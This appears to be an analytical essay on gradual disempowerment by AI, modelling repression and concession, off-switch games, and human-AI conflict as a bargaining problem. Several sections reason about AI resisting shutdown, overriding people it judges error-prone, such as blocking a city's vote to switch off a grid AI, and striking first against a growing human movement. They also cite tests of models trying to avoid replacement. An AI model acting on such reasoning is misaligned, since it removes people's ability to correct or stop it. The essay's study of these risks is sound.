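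*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk, the slower kind that Jedlička finds unrealistic, is that smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's illustrative scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance have weakened institutions.

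Kasirzadeh also describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance and control. An uprising, or the crackdown on it, could plausibly trigger the collapse. But accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment. A collapsed state might be too weak to suppress anybody, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave people with no influence even in a rich and stable society.

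In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said gradual disempowerment would most likely continue until much of the military is automated or people have much weaker ties to the state. He expects it to end quickly after that, probably with a coup or with "some new weird quasi-cartel government" taking over in a way that nobody expected. He and his coauthors wanted to show that people could lose control even without such a takeover, but he doesn't think that is the most likely outcome.

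In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic argued that everyone was unlikely to lose power as long as AI systems did not lie egregiously, AI had no strong legal rights, and no world war threatened. A coauthor replied that serious disempowerment was possible without any of these conditions completely failing, though AI's lack of rights would probably be the first to weaken. The coauthor added that they were interested in gradual disempowerment largely because they thought it raises the risk of a takeover, and acknowledged that the paper hadn't explained this connection very well.

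Each time people hand over weapons, money or decisions to AI, a takeover has less left to seize, and fewer people remain who understand the systems well enough to stop it. This means the risks of gradual disempowerment and takeover overlap. Someone who gives each a 10 per cent chance can't simply add the figures to get 20 per cent, because both may include some of the same futures. A takeover might also happen before the gradual process had gone very far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual loss as the baseline only if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

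### Whether the danger is just tyranny or takeover

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. This suggests an objection to treating suppression after a gradual loss of control as a separate danger. If AI systems obey people, somebody has to order the suppression, so the danger is human tyranny. If the systems don't obey, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover that comes late.

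Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that everyone could lose power to obedient AI. If human work became worthless and AI earned no wages, all income would go to the people who owned capital. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to agree on a way to avoid it. This second argument is fairly strong. Davidson also guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

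Everyone else has much less reason for comfort. Davidson accepts that markets and competition could take power away from most people without anyone setting out to seize it. Those people might still revolt, and the few who kept power would have obedient machines to use against them. Calling this tyranny correctly identifies who would be responsible, but it doesn't make suppression less likely.

One possible reply is that institutions could suppress people through many small decisions, without anyone ordering the suppression. Suppose a movement to limit automation plans a march. A bank's AI closes the movement's account to avoid legal trouble, and an insurer's AI refuses to cover the event. A social media platform shows the announcement to fewer people because similar posts have led to disorder. The police force's AI sends extra patrols to neighbourhoods where its records show past arrests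 of protesters. Together these decisions prevent the march, even though each system did what its operator asked.

Automated systems can cause harm that nobody ordered. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They also imagine an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom turn to theft because they can't find work. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, so they arrest more unemployed people, and these arrests make the algorithm's predictions about them still worse.

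Neither example involves suppression, because nobody is trying to stop people from regaining control. The bank in the march example only wants to avoid legal trouble. This neglect would affect the protesters in much the same way as suppression. But if the police had told their AI to reduce the number of disruptive protests, its patrols would be suppression. Several institutions could give their systems similar targets without agreeing on a common plan, so the reply does identify a real possibility.

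It is harder to claim that no human is responsible when AI-run systems kill protesters than when they close protesters' accounts. Before armed machines could fire on a crowd, someone would normally have to approve rules for when they may use lethal force. Whoever approved those rules would share responsibility for what happened, even though they might never have imagined that protest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that it may often be impossible to hold anyone accountable for harmful decisions by AI managers, and that developers may expect nobody to go to prison for them. In that case, officials would have less reason to check what the rules allowed.

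The reply also needs a reason why nobody stops the pattern. After the flash crash, people intervened and reversed the damage. If AI systems obey, a leader who discovers that they are jointly crushing a movement can change their instructions. A leader who knows and does nothing has effectively chosen the result, so the charge of tyranny applies again. The reply is therefore strongest when leaders can't see the overall pattern, or when anyone who tries to change it loses out to competitors. Davidson thinks governments could overcome that competition fairly easily, because they can regulate companies and there are few large AI companies.

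In a middle case between obedience and takeover, AI systems don't seek power but persistently fail to serve people's real interests. Davidson considers this a distinct possibility but doubts that it would last, because millions of superhuman AI systems would be working on alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next one better. If they instead secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

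Even a short period of suppression could do lasting damage, since improving the software afterwards would not revive a movement whose organisers had spent years in prison. The suppression would also be hard to end, because officials who never ordered it would first have to work out which of their systems were causing it, whereas a ruler who ordered a crackdown can call it off.

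## Models of when a government represses and when it concedes

Political economists have modelled mathematically how rulers decide whether to repress or concede. In their models, a small elite faces a population that might revolt, and the elite picks whichever response leaves it best off. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known models of this kind to explain how democracy arose, mostly with nineteenth-century Europe in mind. The same reasoning helps with AI because the elite's choice depends on what people can still threaten and how much their work is worth.

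### Why a rich elite would give poor people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich rulers let the poor vote because they feared revolution, even though poor voters could be expected to tax the rich. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, the year after the Swing riots, and said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

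In the model, a poor majority lives under a rich elite that sets the taxes. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and is worth attempting only in some years. Each year the elite sees whether this is such a year, then either extends the vote or keeps power and chooses how much to redistribute. The poor then decide whether to revolt. Because the elite would lose everything in a revolution, it will make whatever concessions it must to prevent one.

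Payments to the poor may not be enough to prevent a revolution, because the elite pays only when it is afraid of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poor person earns 25 a year, the highest workable taxes on the rich would raise that to 55, and a revolution would leave each poor person with 45 a year. Receiving 55 every year would be better than revolting. But if revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, a poor person who accepts the payment gets 55 now and can expect an average of only 28 a year afterwards, so revolution is the better choice. If people value each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's, payments alone can keep the peace only when revolt is possible in at least 63 per cent of years.

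This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger. In the model, giving the poor majority the vote solves the problem because they then set taxes in quiet years too.

Oddly, well-organised people may therefore get money instead of power, because if they can threaten revolt almost every year, they can trust the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without handing over control of the government, while Britain and France extended the vote.

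Britain extended the vote more gradually than the model allows. The 1832 Reform Act brought the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, giving the vote to a minority achieves nothing, because the new voters can't outvote the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow gradual reform. They posted a correction to the paper in 2018. For the question of suppression, the model's main limitation is that the elite can't choose to repress.

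### Adding repression

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) models an elite that can make concessions such as redistributing income, share power by democratising, or repress. The elite prefers concessions to democracy because they usually cost it less and leave it in charge.

But if people don't believe the payments will last, paying won't stop the revolt. The elite must then either share power or repress, and it will repress whenever it would lose less from a crackdown than from democracy, even if both sides would have preferred lasting payments.

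Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression* gives another reason why moderate deals fail. A small concession can look like weakness and encourage people to demand more, so the elite may have to choose between full democracy and a crackdown.

In the 2005 book's model, elites are more tempted to repress when inequality is high and when their wealth is easy to tax, as land is. Extreme automation would probably increase inequality. Data centres are also a little like land, since their owners can't easily move them abroad once built. For both reasons, the owners of an automated economy would have a lot to fear from voters.

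Repression can also fail. The book mentions El Salvador, where the elite eventually gave up repression and conceded democracy, and Cuba and Nicaragua, where elites kept fighting until revolutions overthrew them.

### A worked example

The elite represses when a crackdown costs it less than any other response that would work. A simple version of that cost is:

cost of a crackdown = output lost when people stop working + cost of force

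In this invented example, an economy produces 100, and the elite could satisfy people with a concession that costs it 20. A crackdown would stop half of all human work through strikes, arrests and curfews, and the elite would bear the whole loss.

| | Labour supplies 60 | Labour supplies 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost | 30 | 2.5 |
| Cost of force | 5 | 3 |
| Total cost of a crackdown | 35 | 5.5 |
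| Cost of conceding | 20 | 20 |
| Cheaper choice | Concede | Repress |

The right-hand column differs only in that the people's work no longer matters. The elite is no crueller and the people are no angrier. If force costs 3, a crackdown becomes the cheaper choice once labour supplies less than 34, so people could lose this protection while still doing a third of the work. Oil states are the nearest thing to a real-world test.

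The example's figure of 20 for the cost of conceding is probably too low, because people who have lost most of their wages may need much more to be satisfied.

### When growth makes people cheap to satisfy

Enormous growth could reverse the result. Suppose output rises from 100 to 10,000, and keeping everyone comfortable still costs 20. The elite could easily afford that 0.2 per cent of output, but a crackdown that cost 5.5 would still be cheaper. On cost alone, the elite would concede only if crackdowns became more expensive as the economy grew. They might, because a larger economy has more to disrupt. Unrest that stopped 1 per cent of production would cost 100, five times as much as keeping everyone comfortable.

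Even if the crackdown stayed cheap, the elite would save only 14.5 out of 10,000 by choosing it, so a ruler even slightly reluctant to hurt people would pay the 20 instead.

This works for people who want income, but growth doesn't reduce what the elite loses by giving up control. Suppose people demand a vote on how the economy uses its output, and the elite expects them to redirect 30 per cent of it. That would cost the elite 30 in the small economy and 3,000 in the large one, where a crackdown costing 100 would be far cheaper than conceding. A rich automated state might therefore give money generously to people who asked for it but ruthlessly suppress demands for power. The elite would still lose little by granting some kinds of control, such as letting a town run its own schools.

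It may be hard to ask for income without asking for control. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor want the vote because they don't trust the elite to keep paying. The full-time activists in Duvenaud's scenario want bigger payments, but they would have good reason to ask what will happen to those payments once nobody fears the activists. Growth helps a little, since a ruler would save almost nothing by stopping the payments. That is much less reassuring if land or energy becomes scarce, as Duvenaud expects.

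Automation would also make the commitment problem worse. In the 2000 model, the chance that revolt is possible is the same every year, so people who miss one opportunity will get another. If automation steadily weakened the people, this year's opportunity might be their last. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. If an elite could later use machines to carry out a coup, granting the vote would be no more credible a commitment than promising payments.

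People would then need something that rulers couldn't easily take back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses taxing AI services and paying rebates, but it also calls for giving people economic leverage like workers' current ability to withhold their labour. Such leverage would address the commitment problem better than a rebate, provided the state couldn't seize it.

### Soldiers who stand aside

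In the worked example, the elite can buy force, but human soldiers and police may take the money and then refuse to act. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine points out that an army can betray a dictator either by staging a coup or by declining to put down an uprising.

The possibility that human soldiers will refuse orders can reverse the elite's choice, and so could protect people whose labour is almost worthless. In the right-hand column of the table, the elite has 95 to lose, which is everything that labour doesn't supply. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the troops will stand aside and the elite will lose all of it. That raises the expected loss from a crackdown by 19, from 5.5 to 24.5, so the elite concedes.

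If the elite replaces the soldiers with machines that have a 1 per cent chance of failing, its expected loss from a crackdown is about 6.5, so it represses. In this example it concedes only if the chance of refusal is above roughly 15 per cent. As the elite gets richer, it also has more to lose from a refusal, so its incentive to automate its forces grows.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that officers considering a coup must also ask whether they could then defeat the state's enemies. A powerful foreign enemy can therefore keep an army loyal and may give the government less reason to worry about a coup.

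Rulers also depend on supporters outside the army. A common theory in political science holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people who put them there. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on a political science blog, observes that a leader with cheap and reliable automated force could oppress those supporters instead of rewarding them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could also reduce the need for supporters when staging a coup. Generals and party officials might therefore resist automation, even if they cared nothing for protesters.

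*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can break the law and undermine the regime, and are not loyal in any human sense. If AI stays that unreliable, a 1 per cent failure rate is much too low an estimate. But such failures would help protesters much less than human refusal does. Soldiers often stand aside because they sympathise with the crowd, whereas a malfunctioning drone is as likely to shoot more people than intended as fewer.

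### A model with automation in it

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, added automation to a model of revolt. Acemoglu had sketched a simpler version in an earlier essay, *Harms of AI*. In the 2026 model, workers live on wages and capitalists live on the income from machines. Firms automate any task that machines can do more cheaply. A revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is and must guess what the others will do. The chance that the regime survives comes out as:

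P(survival) = (wage + other costs of revolting) / reward for joining a successful revolt

The reward is proportional to capital income per worker, because that is what the rebels would seize. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward is three times capital income per worker and that a worker who joins a revolt loses only the wage. If the wage is 60 and capital income per worker is 40, the regime has a 50 per cent chance of surviving (60/120). If automation moves 20 from wages to capital, the chance falls to 22 per cent (40/180).

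No single firm takes the danger of revolt into account, since its own machines barely affect that danger. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore imagine a "capitalist state" that acts for all capitalists. If this state can only limit automation, it chooses the level that maximizes total wages, even though it acts only in capitalists' interests. Any extra capital income would increase the reward for revolting in the same proportion, so capitalists would gain nothing from it on average.

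The state can also redistribute or repress. Redistribution means taxing income to pay for public services, which workers lose if they revolt. Repression uses a fixed share of output and cuts the chance of a successful revolt to a low level. Once repression has removed most of the danger, the state no longer needs to protect wages, and it automates beyond the point that maximises output.

The main result is that automation and repression reinforce each other. As automation spreads, workers' wages give them less reason to stay loyal, so the state has to redistribute more. In the long run, the best tax rate for capitalists approaches one half, while repression still uses the same share of output as before.

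At full automation, redistribution leaves capitalists with half of output and some risk of revolt. If a revolt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding despite repression, repression is better for them if it costs less than about 47 per cent of output. Few governments have ever spent that much on force. In one of the paper's illustrations, repression costs 65 per cent of output and the state still eventually switches to it, because redistribution leaves too great a risk of revolt.

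The state keeps redistributing in the long run only if repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak. The threat is weak when people would gain little from a successful revolt, so small payments are enough to keep them from joining.

In the worked example, automation favours repression by making a crackdown cheaper, whereas in this model it makes concession more expensive and leaves the share of output that repression takes unchanged. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could also reduce that share, which would strengthen their result.

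Technology can also create new jobs, and the paper includes a version of the model in which firms can invent new tasks for people to do. Firms invent fewer of these tasks than would suit capitalists as a group, but the point at which the state switches to repression does not change.

Another version starts with a democracy, where workers set taxes as high as they can. Once the economy is automated enough, capitalists prefer to stage a coup. If repression cost 10 per cent of output and left a 5 per cent chance of revolt, owners of a fully automated economy would overthrow any democracy that could tax them at more than 14.5 per cent. Many rich democracies already collect over a third of national income in taxes without provoking coups. This suggests that something the model leaves out also protects them, though it doesn't refute the model, because they are nowhere near full automation. One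 possibility, mentioned by Acemoglu and colleagues, is that lobbying and campaign donations keep taxes low enough to make a coup unnecessary.

### How far to trust the result

The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that the reward for revolt grows as fast as capital income. Under this assumption, growth can't make workers cheap to satisfy, because they compare what they have with what they could seize. But real people may at some point stop caring about further gains. Someone with a good house and plenty of free time might not risk death for a share of a trillion-dollar fortune. If so, the payments needed to satisfy workers would grow more slowly than the economy, and redistribution would work much better than the model predicts.

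The model also assumes that a revolt would succeed if every potential rebel joined, unless the state had paid for repression. It therefore describes a period in which a revolt can still succeed. If machines eventually made revolt hopeless even when the state spent nothing on repression, capitalists would have no selfish reason to repress people or to pay them.

The model omits two features of the earlier work. Workers never doubt that the public services will continue, so there is no commitment problem, and this makes redistribution look more effective than it may be. The capitalist state also has no option to share power, which removes a peaceful way to resolve the conflict.

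The state in this model also never combines redistribution with repression, though real governments often do. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Brazil responded to land protests in the mid-1990s with both. Bismarck's Germany banned socialist associations and newspapers in 1878 and introduced health insurance for workers five years later. Combining redistribution with selective repression would suit a government that wanted to give people income but not control, since it could pay most people and arrest the organisers.

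von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In that analysis, automated labour and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy, and automated armies and cheaper repression make the danger worse.

### Changing minds and discouraging dissent

A government may be able to avoid choosing between repression and concession by changing what people want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority approval and can spend money on shaping public opinion. In the model, a single elite does best by dividing the public as much as possible, and it does so faster when AI makes persuasion cheaper. A divided public would also find it harder to organise a revolt, although the model does not cover uprisings.

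A government can also stop dissent before it has to punish anyone. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models individuals deciding how openly to dissent when an authority may be watching and may punish them. It quotes a message from China's internet regulator that "the cyber police are right by your side". If such warnings work, the government makes few arrests and loses almost no output, so it would lose less by suppressing dissent than the crackdown in the worked example suggests.

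This kind of surveillance would also worsen Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem. It would make opportunities for revolt rarer, so people would have less reason to believe any promise of future payments.

### Conscience, divided elites and rival states

None of these models includes a ruler who thinks that shooting protesters is wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat of revolution did more than changing values among elites to win poor men the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but they accept that changing values probably helped, especially in winning the vote for women. Conscience would help most where acting on it requires little sacrifice, as it does when people in a very rich economy ask only for a comfortable income.

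The simplest models also treat the elite as a single person. Historians have argued that some elite factions extended the vote to gain supporters against their rivals, and the 2005 book has a version in which softliners and hardliners disagree about repression. A losing faction in an automated state might also seek popular support, but only if that support still helped it to win. If elections were meaningless and crowds were harmless, it would do better to seek allies among the people who controlled the machines. The machines have no interests of their own in any of these models, so the models can't describe bargaining with AI.

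Rival states could make repression more or less likely. They might give money or weapons to a resistance movement, which would make repression more expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a capitalist state may repress even when redistribution would bring faster growth, because it values the extra safety. A rival that redistributed could then overtake it. But in their model of a fully automated economy, repression brings faster growth whenever it costs less than half of output. In that case, competition between states would favor those that repress.

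## Models of conflict between humans and AI systems

Some models, unlike those of revolt and repression, give AI systems goals of their own, which may conflict with people's. In these models, an AI system may resist people because they are about to stop it from doing something, even if no ruler has ordered it to resist.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to avoid being stopped

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal is enough to make an AI resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops the wider idea of instrumental convergence, that some intermediate steps help with a wide range of final goals. One of those steps is for an AI to keep its present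 goals, since it will stop pursuing them if people reprogram it. So the system has a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it different instructions, which are the two things they would most naturally try.

An AI system that has a reason to resist shutdown may still not resist. A system that runs a logistics company would resist only if it saw the shutdown coming, had some means of preventing it, and would save more deliveries by resisting than it disrupted. The argument that it has a reason to resist also assumes that it cares about what happens after it is shut down. Designers might try to build a system that doesn't, but this is hard.

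### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would leave its own off switch enabled. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options: act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

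Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot does better to leave the off switch alone because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

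Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The robot does better to defer if the human's error rate, e, is below 40 per cent, and to override the human if it is above. This threshold equals the chance that the robot's own plan is bad. When the stakes are the same either way, the robot should defer only to people who make fewer mistakes than it would make by going ahead. If it were 95 per cent sure of its plan, a human who was wrong 6 per cent of the time would be too unreliable to defer to.

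Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the human is perfectly rational, however confident the robot is. They also prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, calls this a "fine balance" between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. The original paper also models people who err mostly when little is at stake, and deferring to them is safer than a fixed error rate suggests.

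### People whom a machine judges incompetent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a well-designed machine should sometimes keep people from stopping it. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

Gradual disempowerment could put adults in the toddler's position. People who no longer run things get less practice at judging them, as in Sahoo's account of institutions that bypass human judgement, so they make more mistakes. The AI systems also gather more data and become more confident in their plans. Both changes make overriding people more likely to be the systems' best option. If the residents of a city voted to shut down the AI that runs their electricity grid, the system might treat the vote much as the car treats the toddler, and block the shutdown for the residents' own good.

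That would be suppression, since its aim would be to stop people from taking back control. Yet the system would not be hostile. It would fit Christiano's definition of intent alignment, because it would be trying to do what people want. The robot also acts on its own estimate of how often people err. An AI that measured human error by how often people disagreed with it would count every attempt to stop it as more evidence of human incompetence.

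The game leaves out the value people place on deciding for themselves. Suppose being overruled is itself worth −5 to them. In the first example, acting at once would then be worth −3, which is worse than doing nothing, so the robot would never override anyone. If people were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, it would drop the plan. A machine that gave enough weight to self-government would therefore leave the switch alone, however badly people chose. But someone would have to build that weight in, and people often don't give each other's self-government that much weight when they think the stakes are high.

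### Why fighting is a puzzle

In the off-switch game, the robot's goals don't conflict with the human's. Models of war start with two sides that want the same resources for different purposes, and even then it isn't obvious why they would fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war always destroys something, so whatever the result, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand.

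*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this argument to AI systems of roughly human ability. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources at stake, each can expect to get 40 per cent, on average, by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when one side is very weak. If people had only a 5 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 4 per cent of the resources to them and 76 per cent to the AI side. Both sides would prefer peace if people got between 4 and 24 per cent. In this model, a weak side gets a small share, but weakness does not by itself lead to violence.

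Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem that also prevents deals between elites and the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's work. He finds a third explanation, that some disputed issues can't be divided, less convincing because the side that gives way can usually get something else in return.

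### When one side is getting stronger

A commitment problem is especially likely when power is shifting. Suppose that humans and an AI side face two periods, each worth 1. In each period they can divide that period's value or have a contest. Whoever wins a contest takes everything from then on, and each contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A contest could be a war or an attempt to shut the systems down by law.

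Humans would win a contest now with probability 0.8 but a later one with probability 0.2. If they contest now, they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is 1. In the second, the AI side could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a contest and would accept nothing less, which leaves humans at most 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3, so humans do better to contest now.

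Both sides would do better under a deal that gave humans everything in the first period and 0.6 in the second. Humans would get 1.6 in total and the AI side 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it can expect from a contest now. But in the second period the AI side could get 0.7 by fighting, and nobody could hold it to its promise.

The result depends on how far the balance shifts:

| Humans' chance of winning later | Value of contesting now | Most they can get by waiting | Better choice |
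|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Contest now |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | Wait, if the AI side offers enough |

Whether an early fight occurs also depends on how much fighting reduces each side's payoff. If the reduction were 0.3, contesting now would be worth 1.3 to humans even in the first row, while waiting could be worth up to 1.5. An early fight is therefore more likely when the losses from fighting are small. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power of this sort.

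The side that is losing strength has the motive to move first. The rising side would rather avoid conflict for now, since it can expect at least 0.7 if it reaches the second period in peace but only 0.3 from an immediate contest. It has a reason to suppress people early only if it expects them to act. Goldstein notes that a rising power may foresee an attack and strike first.

Suppose surprise would raise the AI side's chance of winning now from 0.2 to 0.35, which makes striking first worth 0.6. If the AI side expects humans to contest with probability x, and otherwise to give it nothing in the first period, waiting is worth 0.7 − 0.4x. Striking first is therefore better when x is above 25 per cent. People who talk loudly about shutting AI down, but have no real plan to do it, could raise the AI side's estimate of x above that level and bring on suppression without gaining anything.

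### When people are the ones getting stronger

By the time people try to reclaim control, the shift in power may already have happened. Suppose the AI side now has a 0.8 chance of winning a contest. People begin to organise, train their own engineers and look for ways to cut off electricity to data centres. If nobody stops them, the AI side's chance of winning will fall to 0.2.

The two sides' positions are now reversed. The AI side can expect 1.5 from a contest now and at most 1.3 from waiting, so it has a motive to crush the movement while the movement is still small. If the movement would reduce the AI side's chance of winning only to 0.6, tolerating it could be worth up to 1.7. The same calculation applies to a human elite with obedient machines.

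Of the arguments from these models, this one gives the clearest reason to expect neglect to turn into suppression. People who stay weak threaten nobody, but people who are gaining strength quickly are dangerous to whoever is in charge while they are still easy to beat. A movement with limited aims would be safer, but it would face another commitment problem, because it would have to persuade the other side that it would stop there.

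The numbers are based on the assumptions that the AI side anticipates the movement and understands how strong it could become, and that people would use their new strength to take as much as they could. If the AI side expected reasonable terms from a stronger humanity, it would have less to fear from waiting.

### Why bargaining with AI could be especially hard

Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war between humans and AI, partly because the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see nothing to bargain about. Disagreement about who would win can leave no split of resources that both sides would accept. If humans put their chance of winning at 90 per cent,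 the AI side puts its own at 60 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, then humans will want at least 72 per cent and the AI side at least 48 per cent, which together exceed the total.

Goldstein also expects the balance of power to shift quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. He compares this with Iraq's nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The comparison fits a sudden jump in AI capability much better than gradual disempowerment. When power shifts in small, steady steps, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain, and people may never reach a point where fighting looks better than waiting another year. That would make a peaceful loss of control more likely.

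Goldstein discusses off switches, which are hard to bargain over because whoever controls one becomes stronger. He suggests that the Golan Heights may have posed a similar difficulty in the 1967 war, since the side that held the high ground would have an advantage in any later fight. An AI side could grant people's request for more housing without becoming weaker, but if it gave them a working off switch, it would have to rely on their promise not to use it. The AI side would therefore find it hardest to concede the demand that matters most for human control.

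A war between humans and AI systems might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often hold back at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Few people who wanted to take back control would welcome that idea, and it isn't clear why software would value territory unless its computers were there.

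Human leaders might start the conflict for reasons of their own. Goldstein mentions that a government could blame AI for job losses and attack it as a diversion, much as some scholars say Argentina's rulers used the Falklands War in 1982. His main model leaves out such motives and assumes that both sides act rationally. He calls the result a "worst-case scenario", meaning that war could break out even if both sides made good decisions.

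### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law gives an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's a reason to disempower people before they stop it. The law treats the system as the owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it. The company would want to, because a more obedient replacement could make better use of the same resources, and the state would take the company's side. The article cites tests in which existing models tried to avoid being replaced.

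Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The first number in each cell is the AI side's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI side alone, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for leaving them alone. If humans attack, its payoff is 1,000 for attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

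An "attack" by humans here includes shutting a system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so almost any serious attempt to reclaim control counts as one. Salib and Goldstein assume that such attacks aim to disempower the other side for good, because the other side could strike back after a partial attack. This assumption is reasonable for war but poor for politics. The matrix leaves out small attempts to reclaim control and small concessions. For example, a city that takes its school admissions back from an AI system is not trying to destroy it, and the system may lose little by giving way.

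The result also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, because an AI side that destroyed humanity would lose the people who maintain its power stations, and humans who attacked would lose systems they depend on. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their matrix therefore shows only how conflict could become the default.

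### Peace through contracts

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, because systems that already expect people to delete them have nothing more to lose. They also think a legal right not to be shut down would not be enough. It would transfer value from people to AI, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later, and AI systems would know that.

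The transfer would also work only for some payoffs. In the article's example, the AI side needs at least 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need to keep at least 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans who exploit an obedient AI side get 5,000, so a law that makes them give it 1,500 meets both conditions. If exploitation were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work.

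Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but not a treaty between humanity and AI, because the winner of a war could abolish the court. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either could get from a surprise attack, so each side would want to keep the other around.

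Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones, and wrongly say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 300. Trade beats a prize of 5,000 only if the discount from one trade to the next is below 0.06 per cent. That is plausible if the two sides make thousands of trades a day and expect to go on doing so for years, but much less so if either side expects the balance of power to change soon.

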